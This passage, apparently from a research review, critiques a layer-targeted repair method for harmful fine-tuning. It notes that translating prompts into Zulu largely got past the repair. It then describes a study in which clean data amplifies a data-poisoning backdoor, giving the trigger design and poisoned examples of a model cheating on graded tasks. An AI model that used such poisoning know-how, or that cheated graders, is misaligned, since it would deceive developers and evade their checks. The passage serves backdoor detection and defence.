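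$$\kappa_\ell = \max_{\alpha \in \{0.1,\,0.2\}} \frac{c_\ell^{+}(\alpha) - c_\ell^{-}(\alpha)}{\alpha}$$

A positive score means that strengthening the layer makes the model refuse more, and a negative score means it refuses less. In Llama-3.1-8B, layer 13 has the most positive score (+200), and the neighbouring layer 12 has the most negative (−185). If layer 13 reached its score at $\alpha = 0.1$, the stronger version produced 20 more refusals than the weaker one.

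After harmful fine-tuning, Zhang, Yuan and colleagues trained a small LoRA repair for just these two layers, using 100 harmful prompts paired with safe answers. A router compares each new prompt's activation with those of known harmful and harmless prompts, and switches the repair on only if the prompt looks more like the harmful ones. They tested this on Llama models fine-tuned to classify the sentiment of sentences, on data containing up to 20% harmful examples. The average share of unsafe answers to harmful prompts fell from 11.54% to 0.08%, and classification accuracy hardly changed.

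The choice of layers matters less than this result suggests. The researchers also trained the repair on other layers, leaving out the two they had selected:

| Unsafe answers | Qwen2.5-7B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Corrupted model | 3.2% | 49.4% |
| Repair on the two selected layers | 0.2% | 0.1% |
| Repair on other layers | 0.9% | 0.2% |

In Mistral, where the damage was far worse, repair at the other layers worked almost as well, so successful repair at two layers is poor evidence that those layers carried the corruption. Zhang, Yuan and colleagues describe the most negative layer as the one "most prone to corruption" under harmful fine-tuning, but they calculated its score from the original model. The score measures the layer's effect on refusal before fine-tuning, so it can't show how fine-tuning changed the layer.

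In Llama, layers 12 and 13 are close to layers 13 to 15, where lockstep patching found the largest difference. Refusal may really be concentrated there, but the closeness could also be a coincidence. Zhang, Yuan and colleagues compared SLDR with three other methods of ranking the same model's layers, and each method's top five included at most two of SLDR's top five.

The corrupted weights also stay in the model, and they determine the answer whenever the router doesn't switch the repair on. When the researchers translated harmful requests into Zulu, 61.5% of the answers were unsafe, only slightly below the 66.8% without the repair. Either the router missed many of these prompts or the repair didn't generalise to them.

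### When clean data strengthens a backdoor

Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found in *Homeopathic Learning* that clean examples can strengthen the effect of poisoned ones. Developers usually expect clean examples to weaken that effect or, at worst, leave it unchanged. The researchers told Qwen3-8B to answer only in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers, with no German words, for a user called Michael. Fine-tuning a fresh copy of the model on these lists alone never made it answer in German, even when a prompt mentioned Michael.

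They then mixed the same 5,000 lists with 100,000 lists the model had written for other users without the German instruction. A copy trained on this mixture answered in German 72% of the time when the prompt mentioned Michael, and never when it didn't. Training on the poisoned lists alone for the same number of steps still produced no German, so the longer training wasn't the reason.

Clarke and colleagues suggest that the clean lists help training separate the name Michael from the number task. In the poisoned data, the two always occur together, so training can associate German with the task, and the model behaves normally when the user asks about something else. The clean lists contain the same task without Michael or the German influence, so once they are added, the task no longer predicts German but the name still does. Training then associates German with the name, which can appear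 in any prompt.

The effect also occurs with harmful behaviour. In another experiment, the poisoned examples showed a model cheating on tasks under a system prompt that asked only for answers that would pass the grading. After training on these examples alone, the model gave misaligned answers 6.7% of the time under that prompt, about the same as before this training. When clean examples replaced 80% of the poisoned ones, the rate rose to 15.7%. The rate didn't change under an ordinary assistant prompt, so a general test would not have shown the increase.

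An investigator looking for the source of a backdoor therefore needs to test a suspicious batch of examples together with the rest of the training data. Fine-tuning a fresh copy of the model on that batch alone may produce no damage, even if the batch caused the backdoor as part of the larger dataset.

Clarke and colleagues mixed the clean examples into the same training run, so they didn't show that clean retraining *afterwards* strengthens a backdoor. But the effect was strongest when the clean examples matched the poisoned ones in task and format and lacked only the trigger and the planted trait. A developer trying to repair a model would naturally choose examples like these. Because they don't contain the trigger, they don't directly train the model how to respond to it. Good results on similar examples after retraining are therefore no evidence that the backdoor is gone. Developers also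 need to test the repaired model on prompts that contain the trigger or, if the trigger is unknown, on prompts that closely resemble the suspect data.
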